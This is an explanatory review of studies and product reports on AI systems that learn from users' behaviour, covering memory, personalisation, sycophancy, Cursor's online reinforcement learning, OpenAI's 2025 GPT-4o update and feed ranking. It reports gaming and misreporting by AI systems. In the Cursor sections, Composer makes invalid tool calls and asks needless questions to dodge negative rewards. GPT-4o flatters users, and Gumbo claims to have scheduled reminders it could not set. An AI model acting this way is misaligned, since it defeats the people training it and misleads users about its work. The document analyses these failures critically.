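The Brier score measures how accurate the confidence scores are, and lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The full system's score of 0.17 is much better than that of the version without retrieval, but a system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored 0.18. The highest confidence scores were still informative, because participants judged every statement with a confidence of 10 to be true.

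Some errors came from emails that had little to do with the person. For example, a phishing email led the system to infer, with fairly high confidence, that one participant had a particular interest. Participants also flagged seven of the full system's 180 statements as violations of their privacy, and one participant was surprised to see friends mentioned by name.

A second study followed five people for five days, all of them acquaintances of the researchers or acquaintances of acquaintances. The system continually updated its record from their screens. It ran silently for the first day, and after that an assistant called Gumbo used the record to offer help. At the end, participants reviewed a sample of statements and judged 79% to be true. Some of the statements were simple facts, such as where someone worked, so the figure doesn't show how well the system inferred preferences.

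The Brier score in this study was 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 a system would get by assigning every statement a confidence of 0.5. Shaikh and colleagues found that the errors came from too little confidence in true statements. That is safer than too much confidence in false ones, but it means low confidence was a poor guide to which statements were wrong.

Participants didn't always welcome true statements about themselves. The record included "P4 is unhappy with their job" and a statement that another participant was struggling to fix bugs. Each participant marked the statement about them as correct. One participant found such statements judgemental, while another felt "validated" by one about stress. A third wanted to hide any statements about ability, even true ones.

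### What people wanted from the assistant

Gumbo weighs the value of a suggestion against the cost of an interruption. Let P be the probability that the user would find it useful, B its benefit if so, C₁ the cost of an unwanted suggestion and C₂ the cost of withholding a useful one. Gumbo makes the suggestion if PB − (1 − P)C₁ is greater than −PC₂, which is the same as

P > C₁/(B + C₁ + C₂)

With B = 5, C₁ = 4 and C₂ = 1, it needs a probability above 0.4. A language model estimates all four quantities from the user's record, so a false entry such as "prefers takeaway" can affect both what Gumbo suggests and its estimate of how welcome the suggestion will be.

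Participants gave 25% of the suggestions a score of 6 or 7 out of 7. Another 21% were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. One participant was thrilled with its guide to turning on email notifications, and another tried and adopted its advice on slide transitions. A participant who enjoyed planning trips, which was in the record, was pleased that Gumbo offered a few ideas for a honeymoon instead of a complete plan. But Gumbo also suggested things that people had already done or were just finishing, and it claimed to have scheduled reminders, which it could not do.

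Two of the five participants wanted to keep using the system. The participants may have been more tolerant than most users, since taking part required trusting the researchers with everything on their screens.

### Models trained on ratings from two years earlier

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested a larger group with explicit feedback instead of everyday behaviour. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated answers from language models and described how they wanted AI to behave. In 2025, 530 of them returned for a single session of about 52 minutes, in which they compared four models:

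- a base model, Llama 3.1-8B with its standard training
- a pooled model, which is the base model trained on everyone's ratings with direct preference optimisation
- an individual model, trained on the same ratings but with an extra set of numbers for each person, which goes in front of the prompt as if it were ten more words
- a prompted model, an untuned Llama that received the person's demographic details, in some cases with a summary of their past preferences.

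The individual model resembles a user adapter, except that its training also changed the weights that all users share. Each person's numbers are a weighted mixture of components common to everyone, so the model can use what it learned from other people's ratings.

Participants wrote an opening message, saw all four answers without knowing which model wrote each, and chose a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. They did this for four kinds of conversation, including one about emotional wellbeing.

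| Model | Favourite first answer (%) | Final rating compared with base (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8 | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5 | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7 | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on people's ratings in general. The individual model beat the pooled one by only 1.5 points in the final ratings, and the two did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57, and the prompted model wrote the shortest answers. After adjusting for length, the individual model still beat the base model, but the pooled model's lead shrank more. Prompting did poorly with small models and simple prompts, but Kirk and colleagues expect it to work better with leading models.

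Participants also chose which model's first answer felt most personalised. The four models ranked in the same order as before, so people chose the base model, which had no information about them, more often than the prompted model, which did. Their choice matched their favourite answer 79% of the time, so they seem to have used "personalised" largely to mean "good". When they later rated how likely each model was to know their preferences, the individual model scored 1.45 points out of 100 above the pooled one, so they had at most a slight ability to recognise the model made for them.

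The two-year gap probably did little harm, because 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 description still reflected what they wanted. But the descriptions covered general wishes about how AI should behave, and people may readily agree with something they wrote themselves.

Participants' behaviour was a poor guide to which model they said they preferred. Signals such as which model they wrote to first, or how much they wrote to each, identified their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Participants also found it more acceptable for a system to learn from ratings and stated preferences (an average of 74 points out of 100) than to infer things from chat history or personal characteristics (53 points).

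Training on ratings also made the models more sycophantic, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale. With length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy came with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. At that rate, the increase in sycophancy would add about 1.1 points to a rating. The increase in specificity would add 2.2, so flattery explains only part of the models' appeal. These are correlations, but they show why approval in a short session is incomplete evidence that a model serves the user well.

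### Simulated users compared with the people they imitate

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographic details, values and description of how AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the participant's real conversations; in the other, it did so after holding its own. The table compares its rankings with the participants', and the last column is calculated from Kendall's τ, the paper's correlation measure.

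| Source of the ranking | Same favourite as the participant (%) | Pairs of models in the same order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 25 | 50 |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 32 | 56 |
| Simulated user, participant's conversations | 40 | 61 |
| Participant's own ratings | 69 | 79 |

The last row shows how closely participants' ratings matched the rankings they gave in the same trial, which is a more realistic standard than perfect agreement.

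The simulated results matched the human ones much better when averaged over everyone, with a correlation of at least 0.98. But that correlation covers only four models, and the version that read the real conversations ranked the pooled model above the individual one. Simulated users were therefore useful for estimating which method is more popular, but poor at predicting what a particular person would prefer.

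They also had biases that people lacked. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the model listed first as the best in 45% of trials and the one listed last in 7%. Participants' first choices were spread almost evenly across the positions.

When a real user became more agreeable, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, but when a simulated user did, the model tended to become less sycophantic. Tests with simulated users could therefore miss cases in which a person and an assistant reinforce each other's agreement. GPT-4o is an old model, and researchers have since built more sophisticated simulators, so these results don't show the limits of simulation.

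### Asking before a preference takes effect

*Designing with Cinematic Language* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes CineAssist, a program for planning and generating short video clips. The program infers a user's preferences from behaviour but lets the user decide whether to apply them. When the user picks one option over another or edits a shot, CineAssist records the choice together with its context. For example, if someone conveys loneliness by leaving empty space around a character instead of centring him, CineAssist records a preference for empty space when conveying loneliness in that kind of scene, not a general preference for it.

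Each preference starts as "observed". As the user makes consistent choices in similar contexts, it becomes "tentative" and then "corroborated". Conflicting choices make it "contradicted" and, if they continue, "retired". When a new task resembles the original context, CineAssist shows the user the most relevant corroborated preferences. The user can confirm or dismiss each one for that task, and only confirmed preferences affect the video.

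If Ruth's assistant worked like CineAssist, five orders during one illness might be enough to corroborate a preference for takeaway. But it would have to ask before acting on that preference, so Ruth would have to answer a question rather than go without a week's groceries. However, CineAssist also treats confirmations as evidence, so if Ruth accepted a suggestion merely because it was convenient, she would strengthen a preference that the assistant had proposed.

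He and colleagues tested CineAssist with six professionals, three from film and three who make visual content with AI. Each completed five tasks while the system recorded their choices. In a follow-up, the participants compared two unlabelled videos for each of six new images, one made with the preferences the system had learned from them and one without. The reported match with their preferences was 77.8%, which corresponds to 28 of 36 comparisons, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The result is encouraging, but only six people took part.

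Participants didn't operate the system during the follow-up, so the follow-up didn't test the confirmation step. One film professional liked being able to decide scene by scene whether to apply a preference. However, He and colleagues report no figures for how long confirmation took, how many suggestions people saw or how many they dismissed.

Those figures could help determine whether asking before applying a learned preference saves time. Suppose the preference is wrong for the task one time in four, and undoing it takes a minute. Applying it without asking then wastes 15 seconds on average, so asking saves time only if the user can answer faster than that. A longer check can still be worthwhile if the user might not notice the mistake or can't easily undo it, as when an assistant cancels Ruth's vegetable delivery.

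### Whether weeks of context make an assistant more agreeable

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. Afterwards, the researchers gave five models ten descriptions of everyday conflicts, based on Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

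Each model replied in three conditions: with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short profile drawn from that history. The changes in the table are regression estimates, in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context (%) | Change with full history | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
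| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | Not significant | Not significant |

The profiles had a large effect on some models, but they came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain much of the effect. Unrelated conversations with nothing about the student also raised the rate by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini, so learning about the user was not the only cause. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), a benchmark of three memory systems, also reports that memory can increase sycophancy, but it didn't follow people over time.

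The students also judged what two of the models had inferred about their political views. They rated GPT 4.1 Mini's description at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. When a model inferred a student's views correctly, its explanations of political issues moved about 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to those views on a four-point scale. So an accurate model of a user can make an assistant's answers more one-sided.

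Jain and colleagues tested the models only once, after the two weeks, so their results don't show whether the replies became steadily more agreeable as the history grew. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) measured people's reactions repeatedly in a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. The researchers assigned participants to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day and answered questions after each conversation.

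Over the three weeks, people felt slightly more understood by both the agreeable and the neutral chatbot, and this feeling grew faster with the agreeable one. But the researchers erased the chat history after every conversation, so neither chatbot had learned anything about them. If Ruth feels her assistant understands her better each week, that is only weak evidence that its record of her has become more accurate.

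Feeling understood also influenced which chatbot people wanted. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three kinds, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Those people more often gave as their reason that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often mentioned objective advice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes a way to compare approval with results, in which people revise their writing using an assistant's feedback and researchers assess both the final text and the users' opinions.

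### When people gave their judgements

These studies differ in whether the system's information about the user changed, and in when people judged the results.

| Study | Did the system's information about the user change? | When did people judge the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues, emails (18 people) | Yes, with each email | Once, at the end |
| Shaikh and colleagues, Gumbo (5 people, 5 days) | Yes, continually | Statements once, at the end |
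| Kirk and colleagues (530 people, one session) | No | Repeatedly within the session |
| He and colleagues (6 people, five tasks) | Yes, across tasks | Learned preferences once, in the follow-up |
| Jain and colleagues (38 people, 2 weeks) | Yes, the chat history grew | Once, at the end |
| Ibrahim and colleagues (1,364 people, 3 weeks) | No, it was erased each time | After every conversation |

None of the six studies asked people at intervals whether a changing record of their preferences was still accurate. Timing matters here, as it does in tests on recorded histories, because Ruth might agree on the fifth day of flu that she "prefers takeaway" and reject the same entry a month later.

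## What happened in products that learn from their users

Companies can watch millions of people react to a system that keeps changing, many more than any of the studies above could. But most of these systems pool many users' behaviour to update one shared model, so they are only indirect evidence about a record like Ruth's. Much of the information also comes from the companies, which chose what to disclose and may have left out failures they didn't want to discuss or never noticed.

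### Learning from accepted suggestions

Cursor is a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next change and suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model behind Tab runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Accepting or ignoring a suggestion is everyday behaviour, because programmers do it to get their code written, not to teach the model.

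Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trains the model on these reactions. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If p is the probability that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

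0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only if p is above 25%. Training makes suggestions more probable when they earn positive rewards and less probable when they earn negative ones. For 100 suggestions that users accept 20% of the time, the rewards add up to −5, so such suggestions become rarer. At 40% they add up to +15, so they become more common. The threshold contains a judgement about what users want, since it treats one accepted suggestion as making up for three rejected ones. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's length and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

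This kind of training needs users' reactions to the current model, because data from before an update contain no reactions to the updated model's new suggestions. Cursor therefore releases each version to users, collects their responses and trains again, with 1.5 to 2 hours between steps.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would show 79 in the same situations, and users would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. On that reading, users were interrupted less but got about as much help. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether they assigned users to the two models at random. The acceptance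 rate also measures only a programmer's first reaction, and they may delete the code a minute later.

### Retraining an agent several times a day

Cursor also has an agent, Composer, which reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that companies usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the agent is much harder, so Cursor also trains Composer on real users' reactions.

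In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version of its model, converts users' reactions into rewards and uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. It then runs a set of standard tests and releases the new version if it finds no serious decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which compare results from users given the new version with results from users given the old one. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses were also 10.3% faster, which might account for some of the reduced dissatisfaction. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable these small gains are.

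Cursor also describes two faults. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Suppose the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer has a 30% chance of success. Its average reward for trying is −0.4, which is worse than the 0 it gets when the example is discarded. Cursor fixed the fault by counting invalid calls as failures.

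The second fault was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. Some questions are useful, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking them, and its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward. Tab gets a reward of zero for showing nothing, which stops it from making weak suggestions, but a similar zero gave Composer a way to avoid difficult work.

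### Do real users expose these faults?

Jackson and colleagues argue that when a model exploits its reward, the problem is more likely to be noticed with real users than in a simulation. In a simulation, the exploit raises the model's score and nothing else reveals the problem. Real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each exploit "essentially becomes a bug report". The argument depends on how well the reward is designed. If it "truly captures what users want", then a higher reward means a better model by definition.

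The condition did not hold in either of Cursor's cases. Users were probably annoyed by broken tool calls, but Cursor discarded those examples, so their annoyance did not affect training. The reward kept encouraging Composer to ask clarifying questions, and Cursor found the fault by monitoring how often Composer edited code. Real users can help expose a fault, but only if the company records their reactions and checks something other than the reward.

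Users would also miss some faults. Composer receives feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit with a security flaw that nobody finds for six months could count as a success. Someone who gives up on a task may not complain, and someone who does complain may have changed their mind about what they wanted, as the studies of chat logs found. Cursor could detect more of these problems by checking a sample of edits months later and keeping the results out of the reward.

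Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a complete result. It is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. This would suit a company with its own coding conventions, but temporary circumstances that would hardly affect a model trained on feedback from all of Cursor's users could skew one trained on feedback from a small group. For example, if a team of ten rushes for a week to meet a deadline and accepts code it would normally reject, the team's own model could learn the lower standard as a lasting preference.

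### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

With Composer, the model found ways around users' disapproval. The best-documented failure at OpenAI was different, because many users approved of the faulty behaviour.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

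An invented example shows how this could happen without anyone changing the main reward. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 30% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.69. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70. Both rewards still contain useful information, but their relative weight determines which behaviour the model learns. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

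The update also included changes to memory and fresher training data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed to the shift. It says that user ratings "likely" amplified it. OpenAI has seen a user's stored memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer on another possible factor, a system message (standing instructions to the model) with "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's account doesn't describe retraining the model without each change in turn, which would have helped to separate these causes.

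Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had also discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests liked it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

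Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Several versions of the update passed the early tests. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one version, HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. OpenAI released it anyway. Staff later concluded that HH behaved this way because training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

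This account casts doubt on one of OpenAI's proposed remedies. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and promises to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But longer-term signals don't help if they have the same bias as short-term ones. People also came back to HH more often, and daily return is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up. As in the two-system model, people may return because a product helps them or because they find it hard to resist.

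### The rollback and what followed

OpenAI monitored the new version for two days. Users complained publicly, and by Sunday 27 April the company had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system message to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The public complaints revealed a specific kind of behaviour that didn't show up in average approval, but they don't show that most users disliked the update, since people who complain aren't a random sample.

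The rollback removed the worst behaviour, but the restored version was still sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version came from late March and was one of the last couple of updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a possible reason to block its release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates.

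For its next major model, GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the default model scored 0.052 on a fixed set of test conversations (lower is better), compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These results look like a large improvement, and the second is more convincing because it comes from real conversations. But OpenAI trained the model to do well on a sycophancy score and also chose how to measure sycophancy afterwards. If the measure misses subtler forms of flattery, training may have pushed the model towards those.

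Users' approval continued to influence ChatGPT. Some people found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon made it warmer. OpenAI said in an announcement, quoted in the forum discussion *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

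When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, and some protested, according to Fortune (2026). These people had used it for months, knew the alternatives and said they wanted to keep it, so their preference was more than a momentary reaction. But their daily use and protests can't establish whether GPT-4o was good for them.

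### A style for some users that spread to everyone

A later, mostly harmless fault shows that an update meant for one group of users can affect others. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including a playful one called "Nerdy" that was enthusiastic about science. OpenAI rewarded the model for matching this style when the option was on. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the models unexpectedly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often, including in answers to people who had never chosen Nerdy.

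The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward for the personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than comparable answers without those words. As the words became more common during training with the Nerdy instructions, their use grew by nearly the same proportion without those instructions.

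The reward applied only to Nerdy, but the update changed weights that all users shared. OpenAI also used the model's own answers as examples in later training, which could reinforce the habit again. The company retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

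The fault began with a reward that OpenAI designed, but a preference learned from users' behaviour could spread in the same way. If Ruth's assistant learned to mention takeaway because some users order it often, and stored this in shared weights, it might start mentioning takeaway to people who always cook. A separate adapter for each user would prevent this kind of spread, provided the company didn't train the shared model on the adapters' output.

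### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies have learned from users' behaviour for much longer than chatbot companies have. Their systems typically predict which posts a user will click on, reply to or spend time reading, and show those first. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking also matched what users said they wanted. Unlike the accounts from Cursor and OpenAI, this evidence came from outside the company, and the researchers published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

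The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, keeping them hidden during collection. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they described the emotions in the tweet and their own reactions, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

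Comparing the two sets helps separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom people chose to follow. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations of the ratings for the latest tweets.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | – | +0.24 |
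| Reader's view of the opposing political side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, people in the study liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the latest ones. But the ranking chose angrier political tweets, and people wanted those less. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. The company could therefore have seen its main measure improve while its users thought the political tweets they were shown had got worse.

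Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person, using the ten tweets the person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter's ranking chose, mainly because the new feed left out tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may sincerely want a feed that agrees with them, so following their stated preferences can create a different problem by showing them less from the other side.

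A small change to the method greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. When a person rated several tweets equally, the researchers broke the tie in favour of less hostile ones instead of choosing at random. This rule adds a value judgement that didn't come from the user, much like the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for.

The experiment has other limits. Twitter's ranking had already selected about half of the available tweets, so polite posts from the other side may have been scarce. The sample was younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall. The study also looked at each feed at only one point in time, so it can't show whether months of ranked tweets changed what people wanted. Ranking may also have affected the comparison feed, since people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

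People may also judge a whole feed differently from the individual posts in it. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults considered the balance and diversity of the feed as a whole, and weighed qualities such as trustworthiness and relevance against each other. Someone might want one angry political post a day but not ten, and adding up their separate answers about each post would not show this.

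A newer study of X (formerly Twitter), *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), measured users' values instead of their opinions of each post. According to Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), 715 users completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values, and the researchers compared their answers with the posts in two feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed. The researchers attribute this to users' tendency to engage more with posts they disagree with.

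This result seems less favourable to the algorithm than the earlier audit, which found a slight overall preference for ranked tweets. The difference may be because people sometimes welcome posts that conflict with their values. For example, a person who values peace may still want to read about a war. Stanford also says the feed drifts further from what users care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour, but comparing two feeds can only show that there is a mismatch, not whether it grew.

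### Detecting and undoing a bad update

The products differ in how fast they learn and in how people discovered their faults.

| System | Signal | Delay before an update | Scale | Who noticed the fault | How the company undid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5–2 hours | 400 million requests a day | No fault reported | – |
| Cursor Composer | Edits and users' reactions | About 5 hours | Billions of tokens per update | Cursor, by monitoring edits in one case | Changed the reward |
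| GPT-4o | Thumbs ratings, among other rewards | Until the next release | 500 million users a week | Some testers before release, many users after | Changed the instructions, then restored an older version |
| ChatGPT's Nerdy personality | A reward for playful style | Until the next model | 2.5% of responses at first, then all users | Users and employees | Removed the reward, filtered data and added instructions |
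| Twitter's ranking | Replies, viewing time and other engagement | Not disclosed | 806 users in the audit | Outside researchers | No reversal reported, but users could choose the latest tweets instead |

Fast updating lets a company correct mistakes quickly, but it may also make the model learn from temporary circumstances. Pooling data from many users limits the effect of one person's flu much better than that of an epidemic. If thousands of people with flu order takeaway in the same week, a model that retrains every five hours could change its suggestions for everyone before those people recover.

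A/B tests, which compare an old version with a new one, can't detect a fault that their measures count as success. OpenAI trained and tested GPT-4o partly on users' approval, so the test was likely to favour flattery for the same reason as the training. A company needs at least one measure that it keeps out of the reward. Once OpenAI had used its sycophancy score to train GPT-5, it needed other evidence to check whether the score had missed something.

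Averages also hide harm to small groups. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI estimated 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about seven people in a test with 10,000. If an update made all seven switch from approving to disapproving, the overall approval rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. If they liked being agreed with, as the susceptible users did in the simulated experiments on manipulation, it wouldn't fall at all. To detect this kind of harm, a company would have to look for it in the conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI wasn't yet searching for signs of psychological distress when the problems began.

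### Systems that adapt to one person

Assistants increasingly combine a shared model with information about each user. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (ziyunli) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that describes both in ChatGPT. OpenAI trained GPT-4o's shared weights on choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. ChatGPT's personalisation feature separately draws on earlier conversations and a set of facts about the user, and can mirror the user's tone.

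In May 2026, OpenAI extended this kind of personalisation with a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, which draws on more of each user's context. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that some paying users got the feature first. OpenAI also said that the model made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions in areas such as medicine, law and finance. That test measures factual accuracy, and a model could do well on it while still having an outdated or mistaken picture of what a particular user prefers.

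Faults in individual users' records are harder to notice than faults in a shared model. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, many people saw the same behaviour and compared examples in public. If Ruth's assistant wrongly records that she prefers takeaway, nobody else sees the mistake, and she may assume that takeaway suggestions are normal. An A/B test could compare two rules for updating records across thousands of users, but it wouldn't show whether Ruth's own record is right. The company could at least monitor how often users delete entries, reject suggestions based on them or correct the same mistake twice.

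Restoring an older model wouldn't repair the records either. If a faulty version wrote "prefers takeaway" in Ruth's record during her week of flu, the older model would still read that note and act on it. If each entry were labelled with the model version that wrote it, the company could find the faulty version's entries and check them against Ruth's later behaviour, without erasing everything else the assistant had learned that week.
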